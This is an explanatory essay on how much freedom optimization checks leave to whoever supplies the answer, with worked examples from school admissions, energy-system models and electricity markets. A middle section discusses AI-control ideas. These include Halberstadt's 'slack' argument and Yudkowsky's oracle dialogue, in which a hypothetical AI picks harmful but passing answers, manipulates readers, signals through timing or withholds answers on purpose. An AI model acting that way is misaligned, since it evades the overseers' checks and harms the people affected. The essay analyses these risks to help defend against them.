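# How much choice an optimization check leaves to the answerer: tolerances, ties and tie-breaking rules

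## What the checker tests and what it leaves open

Mathematical optimization means finding the best choice among those that a set of conditions permits. Hospitals use it to draw up rotas, airlines to assign crews, and grid operators to decide which power stations will run tomorrow. Each problem has an objective, which is a quantity to minimize or maximize, such as total cost, and constraints, which are the conditions a plan must meet. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the example of an investor who decides how much to put into each asset, subject to a budget, a minimum return and limits on each holding. A plan that satisfies every constraint is feasible, and the optimum is the best objective value that any feasible plan reaches.

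Finding the optimum of a large problem can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking a proposed plan is usually quick. So people who need a plan often get it from a supplier, here called the answerer, such as a commercial solver, a contractor or, lately, an AI system. The recipient does not have to trust the answerer, because she can run a checker, a procedure that accepts or rejects a plan regardless of who supplied it. A typical checker tests whether the plan is feasible and whether its objective value is close enough to the optimum. Often many different plans pass both tests. The answerer then chooses which of them the recipient gets, and she may never learn that there were others.

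### Twelve ways to fill three places

A school has three free places. The applicants are three single pupils, A, B and C, and a pair of twins whose parents will send both or neither. The school wants to fill as many places as it can, so admitting the twins is worth 2 and admitting a single pupil is worth 1. The only constraint is the limit of three children, which leaves twelve feasible selections.

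| Places filled | Selections | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | twins and A; twins and B; twins and C; A, B and C | 4 |
| 2 | twins; A and B; A and C; B and C | 4 |
| 1 | A; B; C | 3 |
| 0 | nobody | 1 |

Suppose the school leaves the selection to an answerer and accepts only a full intake. Four answers pass. If the school also accepts an intake with one empty place, eight pass. The answers that pass a check form its accepted set. The tolerance, written ε (epsilon), is how far an answer may fall short of the optimum, measured as a fraction of the optimum. The optimum here is 3, so allowing one empty place is a tolerance of one third.

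That is a very loose tolerance, and real ones are usually far smaller. But even the exact test, with no tolerance, leaves four answers, and they differ in which children get places, which is what the families care about. For each child, there is a full intake that includes them and another that leaves them out. The school's objective depends only on how many places are filled, not on who fills them.

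### Closeness to an unknown optimum

The school can easily see that nobody can fill more than three places out of three. In a problem with thousands of variables, nobody knows the optimum, and a checker that had to compute it would make the answerer unnecessary. The checker can instead use a bound, which is a proven limit that no feasible answer can beat. When minimizing cost, a bound is a number L such that every feasible plan costs at least L. The optimality gap is the distance between an answer's cost and the best proven bound.

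Write c for the cost of the proposed answer and OPT for the unknown optimum, and assume that costs are positive. The checker accepts if c is at most (1 + ε) times L. Since L is a proven lower bound, L is at most OPT, and so

c ≤ (1 + ε) L ≤ (1 + ε) OPT.

Any answer that passes is therefore within the tolerance of the true optimum, even though the check doesn't use the optimum's value. (Costs must be positive because 1 + ε times a negative optimum would be below the optimum, so even the best answer would fail.) The lecture notes *Dual Fitting* use the same inequality to judge approximate solutions of integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. They compare a feasible solution with a feasible solution to a companion problem, the dual. Any feasible solution to the dual gives a bound on the optimum, so if the two values are within a factor c of each other, the first solution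 is within a factor c of the best possible. *Lagrange Duality* notes that the optimum lies between the bound and the cost of the current answer, so a solver can stop once that interval is short enough, with proof that its answer is close enough to optimal.

The gap test gives a guarantee about one answer to one problem. The theory of approximation algorithms uses a stronger guarantee, which Räcke's *Approximation Algorithms* defines as a factor that a method stays within on every instance. Proving that requires knowledge of the method. The gap test doesn't require such knowledge, so it suits an answerer whose workings are secret or too complex for anyone to understand.

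A lower bound that is too low leaves the answerer less choice and can make the check reject even the best answer. Suppose a builder needs ten tonnes of gravel and can buy from two quarries, one at 20 euros a tonne and the other at 30. Every tonne costs at least 20 euros, which proves a lower bound of 200, and buying everything from the cheaper quarry attains it. With a tolerance of 10%, the builder accepts any bill up to 220 euros, so the answerer can buy up to two tonnes from the more expensive quarry. If the builder can prove only that gravel costs at least 19 euros a tonne, the bound drops to 190 and the highest acceptable bill to 209, so the answerer can buy at most 0.9 tonnes there. If the proven price is only 15 euros, the limit is 165 and no purchase passes, including the best one.

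A weak bound thus makes the check stricter. The check may reject good answers, but it never accepts one outside the tolerance. A false bound can let through answers outside the tolerance. If the answerer could persuade the builder that gravel always costs at least 25 euros a tonne, bills up to 275 euros would pass, and three quarters of the order could go to the more expensive quarry. The bound must therefore be proven. The answerer may supply it, provided that it also supplies a certificate, meaning data that lets the checker verify the bound.

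For a maximization problem, the checker instead needs an upper bound U and accepts any value of at least (1 − ε)U. With U = 3 and a tolerance of one third, the school accepts any selection that fills at least two places. A looser bound of U = 5, based only on the number of children who applied, is also valid, but it raises the threshold to 3⅓ places, so the school would reject all twelve selections.

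The gap test is sound no matter who the answerer is. *Provably safe systems* (2023) makes the corresponding point about mathematical proofs in general, which people can validate whether or not the AI that produced them shares their goals. But a valid proof that a purchase costs at most 10% more than necessary proves only that, and the builder still does not know why two tonnes came from the other quarry.

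### AI systems that supply the answers

AI systems already work under checks of roughly this kind. The best-known case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A human programmer supplies instructions, some initial code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs. Large language models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores each new version, and only correct programs with top scores go back into the pool for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same division of labour and applies it to open problems in mathematics. There the programs are mostly search procedures that look for the mathematical object.

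Some of the results have gone into industrial scheduling and chip design. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) repeats the developers' report that AlphaEvolve produced a scoring rule for Borg, which assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found redundant logic to remove from an arithmetic circuit in TPUs, Google's AI chips.

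A figure like 0.7% measures how well the chosen rule performs. It doesn't show how many other rules would have performed as well, and the evaluation doesn't require that count. The check is looser than a gap test in one respect, because the evaluator ranks programs against each other without requiring a proven bound for any of them. A program then only has to be better than the previous ones, so the accepted set may include programs far from the optimum.

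These works show that people now accept schedules, circuits and code from AI systems on the basis of automatic scores. None of them describes a model that favoured one passing program over another for ends of its own, and the scoring rule for Borg was simple, which presumably makes it easier to read before use. Whether the choice left by the checker is dangerous depends on why the system picks one passing answer over another.

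### Slack and hidden aims

In a blog post from November, *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, Halberstadt (2021) argues that leaving an AI a choice among answers could be dangerous. He separates two fears about an AI system whose goals differ from ours. It might break out of its computing environment and produce outputs it was never supposed to be able to produce, or it might stay inside and give permitted outputs that lead to harm. Halberstadt regards the first as a security problem, extremely hard but of a familiar type. He argues that the second arises only because the AI has slack, meaning that where several answers are possible, it can pick one according to its own values, and nobody knows how to make sure those values match ours.

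He proposes removing the answerer's choice by asking only questions that have a single right answer and for which a lie can be detected. Prime factorization meets both conditions, since each whole number has one set of prime factors and anyone can multiply them together to check.

A gap test meets Halberstadt's condition on lying but fails his condition on uniqueness. In the school example, the answerer cannot pass off a half-empty intake as a full one, but it can still choose among four full intakes. In Halberstadt's own example, someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that it sorts correctly, and receives one that sorts the list and also starts a nuclear war. The request did not rule out side effects, which a more careful one would. Even after every such repair, a great many harmless-looking programs would sort the list, and the AI would still choose among them.

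For problems with several solutions, Halberstadt suggests disguising the question. The user scrambles the labels at random before the AI sees the problem and unscrambles the answer afterwards, so that the AI cannot tell which solution would serve it in the real world. One reader replied that an AI that knows enough about the world could work out the original question, and Halberstadt sketches such a scenario himself. His worked example is also flawed. He wants a problem to which all others of the kind reduce, but he describes matching up two networks that are identical except for their labels. This is the graph isomorphism problem, and nobody has shown that all the others reduce to it. Other problems do have this property, so a different example would fix this.

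Another reader objected to the whole project, arguing that if the AI is looking for ways to harm us, something went wrong long before the question of how many answers it may choose from. That is a fair point about priorities, but it does not affect the logic of the argument, which is meant for a recipient who cannot tell whether the answerer has such aims.

*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, which Yudkowsky wrote with others for the explanatory website Arbital, includes his dialogue about how far one would have to go to leave an answerer no choice at all. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could still do harm. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, then inside three layers of simulated hardware. The later exchanges exist only as rough notes, but their course is clear. Bob points out that the AI could manipulate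 the people who read its answers, so Alice cuts the answer to a few bits. He says it could also send signals through the time it takes, so she fixes the time. She then wants to ask which of two policies is better, and he replies that even this single choice could steer the world towards some future hostile AI.

In the final design, an AI receives a theorem chosen in advance and tries to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation of mathematics. A verifier checks the proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. No human ever reads the proof. Bob concedes that this might work, but says "unfortunately it's now useless". The researchers he speaks for, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spend most of their effort thinking up the right theorems and seldom need to know whether a given one is provable. If the AI may also propose theorems,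 it regains a rich channel for influencing people.

Bob's claim of uselessness is open to dispute. A later post, *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, collects possible uses, though its author guessed that only two or three were practical with the systems likely to exist before an AI takeoff, and commenters doubted that people could state most of the others formally. The objection is weaker for optimization, because the person with the problem has already stated it mathematically and wants the plan itself from the answerer.

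Even when the output is only 0 or 1, the machine still has some choice, because it can fail to answer. Halberstadt considers a similar oracle and would shut the AI down if it gave up on more than 1% of questions, which limits how often it could withhold a proof on purpose. This works only if the questions are easy enough for an honest system to stay below the limit. A reader commenting on the Arbital page argues that if the AI sometimes declines to answer, it can still cause trouble, and if it always does its best, the user can extract a full solution one digit at a time by asking whether a solution exists that starts with 1, or with 0.

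### Arbitrary and purposeful choice

A conventional solver also picks one answer out of many. It stops at the first plan it can prove is close enough to optimal, and which plan that is may depend on the order in which the user listed the variables, a random seed or the computer's speed. This arbitrary choice can still favour some people by accident. For example, a solver that tries pupils in alphabetical order will favour the same names every year. But this bias has nothing to do with what the outcome means for anyone, and a school that notices it can shuffle the list.

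A purposeful answerer picks the accepted answer that suits it best. Suppose that the school insists on a full intake and that an arbitrary solver is equally likely to return any of the four accepted answers. Pupil A then gets a place in two of the four, and the twins in three. An answerer that wants to keep A out can do so every time, whatever those odds, and so can one that wants to keep out the twins, because each needs only one passing answer that leaves the child out.

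The checker cannot tell the two kinds of choice apart, because it tests each answer separately and each one passes. The school might become suspicious after several years, since even-handed choices would exclude A's family five years in a row with a probability of only 1 in 32. But an answerer with an interest in only one of those years would produce no pattern.

A looser test gives a purposeful answerer more outcomes to choose from. If the intake must be full, the answerer can shut out either the twins or any two of the single pupils. If the school accepts an empty place, the answerer can also shut out the twins and one single pupil, or all three single pupils. How bad the worst of these choices is depends on what the objective leaves out.

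## Measuring how many answers a tolerance lets through

The school can list all twelve selections and see which ones pass. A problem with thousands of variables has far too many answers to list, so a recipient who wants to know how much choice her check leaves needs another way to measure it. An example with two prices shows what the amount of choice depends on.

A buyer needs 100 units of a good. Supplier W charges 50 euros a unit, supplier S charges 51, and either could fill the whole order. The cheapest plan buys everything from W and costs 5,000 euros. Each unit moved to S adds one euro. If the buyer accepts any answer within 1% of the optimum, the limit is 5,050 euros, and S can supply anything from 0 to 50 units. At a tolerance of 2%, the limit is 5,100 euros and S can supply all 100.

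An answer within 1% of the optimum can give half the order to S, a supplier that the optimal plan doesn't use at all, because S is 2% more expensive than W and the tolerance is half of that. More generally, if S's price is a fraction δ (delta) above W's and the tolerance is ε, S can take up to ε/δ of the order, and all of it once ε reaches δ. If S charged 60 euros, a 1% tolerance would let it supply only 5 units. If it charged 50.10 euros, a 0.2% tolerance would be enough for it to supply the whole order. If the two prices were equal, even an exact check would accept any split of the order between S and W.

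The tolerance is a fraction of the total bill, so when the order is a small part of a larger project, an answerer that cares about one item can use the entire project's tolerance on it. Suppose the 100 units belong to a project whose other costs are fixed at 95,000 euros. The cheapest total is now 100,000 euros, and 1% of it is 1,000 euros. That would cover moving all 100 units to S even if S charged 60 euros each.

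### The range of a single quantity

The buyer can work out S's range by hand. For larger problems there is a general method with three steps:

1. Solve the problem and note the optimum.
2. Keep all the constraints and add a new one, that the cost must be at most (1 + ε) times the optimum.
3. Drop the old objective, pick a quantity of interest, such as the number of units from S, and find its smallest and its largest possible value.

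Each further quantity takes two more solves. If the original problem is a linear program, with a linear objective, linear constraints and variables that can take any real value, the new problems are linear programs of almost the same size. In that case every value between the two ends is also possible, because a blend of two acceptable plans is itself acceptable. For example, an equal mix of a plan that buys nothing from S and one that buys 50 units gives a plan that buys 25 and costs 5,025 euros.

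A recipient who knows only a lower bound L can use the checker's limit, (1 + ε)L, in step 2 to get the exact range that her check allows. She can also verify the range without trusting whoever computed it. If w and s are the units bought from W and S, every accepted plan satisfies 50w + 51s ≤ 5,050 and w + s = 100. Subtracting 50 times the equation from the inequality gives s ≤ 50, which proves that no accepted plan gives S more than half the order. The multipliers 1 and 50 are a certificate, and such certificates exist for every linear program that has an optimum.

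Biologists use the same method, which they call flux variability analysis. They model a cell's metabolism as a linear program in which the variables are the rates of chemical reactions and the objective is usually growth. Many combinations of rates allow the same growth, so they hold growth at its maximum, or a fraction of it, and compute the lowest and highest possible rate for each reaction. If a reaction's range excludes zero, the cell can't grow that fast without that reaction.

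Public planners came to the same mathematics for a different reason. They expected their models to leave out things that matter, such as whether people would accept a new road or power line, so they wanted to see several plans of similar cost. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues, 2021) traces this technique, called modelling to generate alternatives, to a 1982 paper by Brill and others. Their method, hop-skip-jump, finds the optimum, allows some slack in cost, then repeatedly looks for a plan that makes as little use as possible of whatever the earlier plans relied on.

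Planners call the set of all plans within the slack the near-optimal space. A check accepts exactly this set when its bound equals the true optimum. Planners welcome a large near-optimal space because they choose from it. When the answerer is untrusted, it makes the choice instead, but the measurements are just as useful.

### How much room there is in a power system

Some of the largest measurements come from models of future electricity systems. Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, divided Europe into 100 regions and a year into two-hour steps. Their linear program finds how much wind, solar, storage and transmission capacity to build in each place to minimize yearly cost. For a system without greenhouse gas emissions, the lowest cost is 246 billion euros a year. They then applied the range method to the total capacity of each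 technology, for eight tolerances from 0.5% to 10%.

At a tolerance of 0.5%, or about 1.2 billion euros a year, onshore wind can vary by around 200 gigawatts in either direction and offshore wind by around 150. For comparison, the EU had 188 gigawatts of onshore wind in 2022, according to *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (van Greevenbroek, Grochowicz and colleagues, 2025). At higher tolerances, some technologies can be left out entirely.

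| Tolerance | What a fully renewable design can do |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Shift onshore wind by about ±200 GW, offshore wind by about ±150 GW |
| 1% | Build a third less solar power |
| 4% | Do without onshore wind |
| 7.5% | Do without offshore wind |
| 10% | Do without solar power |

The reason is the same as with the two suppliers. Near the optimum, onshore and offshore wind cost almost the same for the job they do, so replacing one with the other hardly changes the bill. The room for substitution grows more slowly as the tolerance rises, because a planner makes the cheapest substitutions first and each further one costs more. Even at 10%, every design needs more than 500 gigawatts of wind power, whether onshore, offshore or both, along with some hydrogen storage and some grid reinforcement.

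These figures come from a single set of cost assumptions and cover only the electricity sector, and Neumann and Brown expect that a model that included heating and transport might behave quite differently. A problem with one clearly cheapest solution would leave much less room for choice. But theirs is not the only model in which costs are flat near the optimum. Pedersen and colleagues used a coarser model, with a single node for each of 30 countries, and found that at a tolerance of 10% the possible capacities of wind and of solar each spanned more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts).

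This measurement takes a lot of computing time. Neumann and Brown computed 1,968 alternative designs: 384 for Europe as a whole, averaging 6.5 hours each, and 1,584 for individual countries, averaging 3.5 hours each. Run one after another, they would have taken about eleven months. A recipient with that much computing power could have solved the original problem herself many times, so in practice she would measure only the few quantities she cares most about.

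### Why single ranges mislead

A list of ranges can make the answerer's freedom look larger than it is. Suppose a third supplier, T, also charges 51 euros. With a tolerance of 1%, S and T can each supply up to 50 units, but no more than 50 between them. A plan that gives 50 units to each fits both ranges, but it would cost 5,100 euros and fail the check. Neumann and Brown make the same point about their own results. For any total within a range, some near-optimal design reaches it, but not every way of making up that total is possible.

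The European results contain several cases of this kind. A design can drop onshore wind for 4% extra cost or offshore wind for 7.5%, but even 10% isn't enough to drop both. Van Greevenbroek and colleagues allowed 5% extra cost in a model that also covers heating, transport and industry. They found that any one of their seven regions can do without hydrogen infrastructure, but only if the others make up for it, because Europe as a whole still needs at least 34 billion euros' worth a year.

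In *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways*, Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters (2025) study hydrogen made in Morocco and shipped or piped to Belgium. They report that none of solar power, wind power or storage is strictly necessary to stay within 10% of the lowest cost. But the plant has no grid connection or other source of electricity, so a design can't drop both solar and wind. A design that gives up one of the three also has to rely more on the others. Designs with little wind power tend to combine solar power with storage and ship methanol, while designs with little storage rely on wind and send ammonia or methane.

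In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) gave 126 residents of Longyearbyen, a settlement on Svalbard in the Arctic, a screen with five sliders for investment in wind, solar, imported fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. The sliders drew on 56,050 designs that the researchers had computed beforehand, with costs up to 125% above the optimum. Whenever someone moved one slider, the limits of the others changed, so that every setting they could reach was a workable system. The sliders therefore showed how the range for each investment depends on the others, which a fixed list of ranges leaves out.

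Ranges can also make the freedom look smaller than it is. Replace S with 100 small farms, each of which can sell one unit at 51 euros. Each farm's range is only 0 to 1 unit, but at a tolerance of 1% the answerer can buy from any 50 of the farms, which gives about 10²⁹ possible choices. If one person owns 50 of them, the answerer can send half the order to that person. The buyer would notice this only if she computed the range for the owner's total, so she has to guess in advance which groupings might matter to the answerer.

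Neumann and Brown faced a mild version of this difficulty. They recorded how evenly each design spread electricity generation across Europe but never optimized for evenness, so they warn that the tolerance may allow designs that are more even than any they found.

### Mapping the whole space

To avoid looking at one quantity at a time, researchers have tried to map the whole accepted set. Pedersen and colleagues start with the extreme designs that the range method gives and wrap a many-sided solid around them. They then search outwards from each face and enlarge the solid to include any acceptable design they find, repeating this until its volume hardly grows. Because any blend of acceptable designs is acceptable, every point inside the solid is a valid design. A computer can therefore sample from it with almost no computation, and they drew 500,000 samples.

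On Pedersen and colleagues' European model, this took 244 solves, while the range method took 12. The range method's twelve designs all lay on the edge of the space, used the entire cost allowance and left large parts of the space unexplored. Most of the 500,000 samples lay nearer the optimum, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that designs there are more likely to be built because more configurations lead to them. That is reasonable if the choice is arbitrary, but an answerer with its own aims has no reason to stay where designs are densest. For such an answerer, the twelve extreme designs may be more informative.

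The solid becomes too demanding to compute as the number of quantities grows. Pedersen and colleagues could not go beyond ten quantities with 64 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so they used the total capacity of each technology, which does not show where that capacity would be located.

*ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) presents a newer algorithm of the same name that avoids computing the solid explicitly. It involves no AI and applies to any convex problem, meaning one in which blends of acceptable answers are always acceptable. The algorithm uses two approximations of the accepted set, and the true set lies between them. The inner one consists of all blends of the designs found so far, so everything in it is acceptable. The outer one consists of everything that satisfies a list of limits that all acceptable designs are known to obey.

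In each round the algorithm finds the point of the outer region farthest from the inner one. It then solves the full model for the acceptable design closest to that point and adds the design to the inner region. If the point itself is not acceptable, the algorithm also adds a limit that cuts it off from the outer region. The rounds stop once the largest distance between the two regions falls below a threshold the user has chosen. The outer region is more useful to a recipient who worries about the answerer, because it proves which outcomes the check rules out, while a collection of sample designs can prove only what is possible.

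Turan and colleagues tested ORACLE on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, with a tolerance of 10%. The six quantities were the capacities of solar, onshore wind, nuclear, coal with carbon capture, gas with carbon capture, and gas without it. ORACLE brought the distance below 1 gigawatt after 30 rounds and below 0.1 gigawatts after 144. Five established methods, including hop-skip-jump and a version of the range method that continues with random searches, didn't get the distance down to 1 gigawatt in 200 rounds.

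The comparison is a little harsh on some of the older methods. Three of them, including the range method, had found designs whose blends filled nearly the same volume as ORACLE's. They mainly lacked a tight outer region, which is needed to show how little a method has missed. They had still missed some designs. For each of two methods, Turan and colleagues looked for the acceptable design that differed most from any the method had found. The range method had overlooked a mix with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas, some of the gas with carbon capture. The nearest design it had found used a lot of wind and no solar. Hop-skip-jump had overlooked a design with plenty of gas, wind and solar, so someone who relied on its results could have concluded that building a lot of wind means giving up the other two.

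### Counting answers in whole-number problems

None of this carries over directly to integer programs, because a school can't select a half-and-half blend of "twins and A" and "A, B and C". The range method still gives correct end points, but the values in between may be impossible, and each solve may be as hard as the original problem. But if every variable must be a whole number within fixed limits, the accepted set is finite, so one can try to list it.

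Solvers for integer programs usually work through a tree of cases. They fix one decision at a time, such as whether pupil A gets a place, and compute a bound on the best answer still possible in each case. They drop a case once its bound is no better than the best answer found so far. To list all the answers within a tolerance, the solver drops a case only when its bound lies outside the tolerance, and it continues until no cases are left. This makes the tree much larger, because the solver keeps close competitors that an ordinary search would drop.

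Commercial solvers offer a version of this as a solution pool. Gurobi's *Solution Pool* explains that, by default, the solver looks for one proven optimum and keeps other answers only if it happens to find them. Users can ask for more. AIMMS's *Solution Pool*, the documentation of a modelling package, describes one setting that collects additional answers unsystematically and another that searches for the n best. Only the systematic setting is of much use for measuring how much choice a tolerance leaves. If a user asks for the 1,000 best answers and all of them lie within the tolerance, the accepted set has at least 1,000 members. If some of them fall outside it, the user has a complete count of the accepted answers.

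Serra and Hooker (2017), in *Compact Representation of Near-Optimal Integer Programming Solutions*, counted the answers to twelve problems from MIPLIB, a public library of test cases. They set each tolerance as an amount added to the optimum, in the problem's units. For seven of the problems, they raised the tolerance until it admitted every feasible answer.

| Problem | Exact optima | Answers within the widest tolerance | Every feasible answer? |
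|---|---|---|---|
| air01 | 2 | 16,899 | no |
| lseu | 2 | 67,250 | no |
| mod008 | 6 | 4,954 | no |
| p0201 | 4 | 34,504 | no |
| sentoy | 1 | 85,401 | no |
| bm23 | 1 | 2,168 | yes |
| enigma | 2 | 4 | yes |
| p0033 | 9 | 10,746 | yes |
| p0040 | 1 | 519,216 | yes |
| stein9 | 54 | 172 | yes |
| stein15 | 315 | 2,809 | yes |
| stein27 | 2,106 | 367,525 | yes |

Nine of the twelve problems have more than one exact optimum, so even a check with no tolerance would leave a choice on them. In stein9, nearly a third of all feasible answers are optimal. A problem with a single optimum, such as sentoy, can also have more than one acceptable answer once the check allows some tolerance. Serra and Hooker note that tolerances in practice are typically much smaller than the widest ones they tried, so the large numbers in the third column overstate what a real check would let through. Twelve small test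 problems also can't show how common ties are in general.

Hundreds of thousands of answers are of little use as a list, so Serra and Hooker store them in a network called a decision diagram. The diagram has one layer per variable. Each route from top to bottom represents one answer, and the route's length is that answer's objective value. Answers that end in the same way can share the last part of their route. For p0040, a diagram with 831 nodes holds all 519,216 answers, while the corresponding tree of cases needs more than 2.7 million nodes. A diagram can shrink further if it also includes some answers outside the tolerance. These do no harm, since a computer can recognize them at once because their routes are too long.

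Once the diagram is built, the shortest route through each link shows which values a variable can take within the tolerance, so no new optimization is needed. If a variable has only one possible value, the answerer has no choice over it. The user can also fix some decisions and see what remains open for the rest, as the Svalbard residents did with their sliders. But someone must first solve the problem exactly and then build the diagram, which took up to several hours even for these small cases.

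If a full list is out of reach, the recipient can ask for a few answers that are as different from each other as possible. Malaguti, Monaci and Paronuzzi (2026), in *Computing diverse solutions to optimization problems*, study how to compute a pool of near-optimal answers that maximizes the total distance between all pairs. One use they have in mind is to take fairness into account. Such a pool shows the recipient that accepted answers can differ by at least as much as the two farthest apart in the pool, though its usefulness depends on how she measures distance.

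Counting has the same weakness, because it gives every difference equal weight. If a haulier has ten identical trucks, each plan for ten different routes has more than three million versions that differ only in which truck drives which route, and probably nobody minds which one the answerer picks. A choice between just two plans may matter more to someone. Serra and Hooker mention a company that was relocating distribution centres across Europe and could move one centre instead of three for an extra cost of 0.4%. That choice would have mattered a good deal to the people who worked at the other two centres, and the owners of power stations have a similar interest in which of two equally cheap schedules a grid operator adopts.

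## What the choice is worth to the people affected: the case of electricity markets

Supply and demand on an electricity grid must balance at every moment, so somebody has to decide in advance which power stations will run. In much of the United States, an independent system operator decides this for a whole region. Each day, the owners of power stations send it offers, which state what they charge to start a station, to keep it running and to produce each megawatt-hour. The offers also include technical limits. Many stations can't run below a minimum output, and some must stay on for several hours once started. The operator then looks for the cheapest schedule that meets the next day's demand.

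Engineers call this problem unit commitment. It is an integer program because a station is either on or off in any given hour. Eldridge and O'Neill (2018), in *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment*, use a model of PJM, the largest of these markets, with 24,264 on-or-off variables. The operator has only a few hours to publish a schedule, so it rarely waits for a proven optimum. PJM's solver stops when it runs out of time or when the gap is small enough. According to *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (Argonne National Laboratory and others, 2024), operators often accept gaps of 0.1% or 0.001%, and the choice among the schedules within those gaps is random.

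That choice affects people's incomes because the schedule determines the price of electricity. Once the operator has fixed which stations are on, the remaining problem is a linear program, and its solution shows what one more megawatt-hour would cost in each hour. Every station running in a given hour receives that hour's price, apart from local differences when power lines are full. If one station replaces another in the schedule, the price can change for all of them, even those whose output stays the same. The price needn't cover the cost of starting up, so a station's income may also fall short of the costs in its offer. The operator then pays the difference, called a make-whole payment.

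Differences between near-optimal schedules mattered little when a regulated monopoly owned all the stations in its region, but they became significant once the stations had different owners (Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill, 2011, *Three-Part Auctions versus Self-Commitment in Day-ahead Electricity Markets*).

### Schedules with similar costs and different winners

Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997) first pointed this out in *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*. They scheduled 17 stations over a week, using data from the Californian utility PG&E. They used Lagrangian relaxation, which puts a price on unmet demand, finds each station's best response to the prices separately, and then repairs the combined schedule so that supply meets demand. Different runs gave schedules of nearly equal cost, but the stations' total profits varied by up to 6% because each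 schedule led to different prices. In a companion paper, *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, Oren, Svoboda and Johnson (1997) found that the effect was worst for the stations that often set the price.

California had planned a central pool like the British one, in which an operator would schedule every owner's power stations. According to *Positioning for a Competitive Electric Industry with PG&E's Hydro-Thermal Optimization Model*, PG&E's demonstration that such a pool could distribute profits unfairly helped it to support a different design, in which owners scheduled their own stations. But scheduling separately loses some of the savings from coordination, and in 2009 California introduced central scheduling after all.

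By then, solvers could find the exact optimum of a realistic problem if given enough time, which made a better test possible. In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets*, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008) used one day's offers from 276 generating units in New England. They first simplified the problem, for instance by ignoring the limits of power lines, and found the optimal schedule, which cost $8.07 million. Then they ran Lagrangian relaxation with eleven different settings, and the resulting schedules cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more.

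In each of the eleven schedules, between 109 and 141 stations had a different surplus than under the optimal schedule. A station's surplus is its income minus the costs in its offer. Its true profit may differ, since owners can misstate their costs. One station that stays off in the optimal schedule ran in some of the eleven and lost up to $13,716, because it produced too little to recover its start-up cost.

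Make-whole payments would cancel a loss like that, but they don't take back gains. Even with these payments included, a station's surplus for the day differed from its value under the optimal schedule by an average of about 850 to 1,230 dollars, depending on the schedule. In every schedule, at least one station's surplus differed by more than 23,000 dollars. Consumers also did worse, because total payments to stations rose by 284,000 to 436,000 dollars, while the eleven schedules cost 43,000 to 147,000 dollars more to run than the optimum. The difference went to the stations' owners as extra surplus, mostly through higher prices.

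These gaps are larger than those operators accept today, so the problem might shrink as solvers improve. Sioshansi and colleagues tested this on New England's full problem, which includes the power lines and buyers' bids. The aim here is to maximize the total gain from trade, so a worse schedule falls below the optimum instead of above it. A commercial solver went through 38 schedules, each better than the last, until it reached the optimum of 10.87 million dollars. The table shows some of them, with make-whole payments included.

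| Schedule | Shortfall in dollars | Shortfall in % | Average change in a station's surplus, dollars per MWh | Largest change, dollars per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130,141 | 1.2 | 0.44 | 3.07 |
| 17 | 13,987 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 18 | 10,023 | 0.092 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 6,976 | 0.064 | 0.17 | 4.13 |
| 20 | 6,768 | 0.062 | 0.20 | 5.61 |
| 21 | 6,506 | 0.060 | 0.19 | 4.30 |
| 34 | 111 | 0.0010 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
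| 38 | 0.09 | 0.0000008 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

(The paper labels its gaps as percentages, but the figures are fractions, so the first schedule's gap is 1.2% and not 0.012%.)

A small gap to the optimum doesn't guarantee that a particular schedule leaves incomes close to their optimal values. Schedule 34 is only 111 dollars short of the optimum, yet it changes the average station's surplus more than six times as much as schedule 17, which is almost 14,000 dollars short. The largest change for any single station in all 38 schedules comes from schedule 20, which the solver found well after it had closed most of the gap. Smaller gaps do help somewhat. The average change is between 0.44 and 0.76 dollars per megawatt-hour in the first twelve schedules and never exceeds 0.27 in the later ones.

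A solver happened to find all of these schedules on its way to the optimum. An answerer that chose its schedule deliberately might do worse, though a tighter tolerance leaves it fewer schedules to choose from.

### Do the differences even out?

If each day's schedule were drawn independently, a station that lost on Monday might win on Tuesday, and its gains and losses would mostly even out over the year. Sioshansi and Tignor (2012), in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, tested this by scheduling the New England stations for every day of 2005 at each of four tolerances, 1%, 0.01%, 0.0001% and zero.

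The differences did not cancel out over the year. Only 105 of the 276 stations had the same schedule in all four versions of the year, and 25 of those never ran. One station would have earned a surplus of $8.1 million under the optimal schedules, $7.3 million with a tolerance of 1%, $13.9 million with 0.01%, and $9.2 million with 0.0001%. At each of the three non-zero tolerances, at least one station lost its entire surplus for the year. Sioshansi and Tignor attribute the lasting differences to schedules carrying over from one day to the next. Starting and stopping a station is expensive, so one that runs today is more likely to run tomorrow.

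A single hour can account for much of a year's difference. On 16 September, one station produced 11,805 megawatt-hours under the optimal schedule and 11,693 under the schedule with a tolerance of 0.01%. But it earned over 234,000 dollars less under the schedule with the tolerance, more than half its total loss for the year. The price in one hour of that day was 502 dollars per megawatt-hour under the optimal schedule and 60 under the other, because a different set of stations was running.

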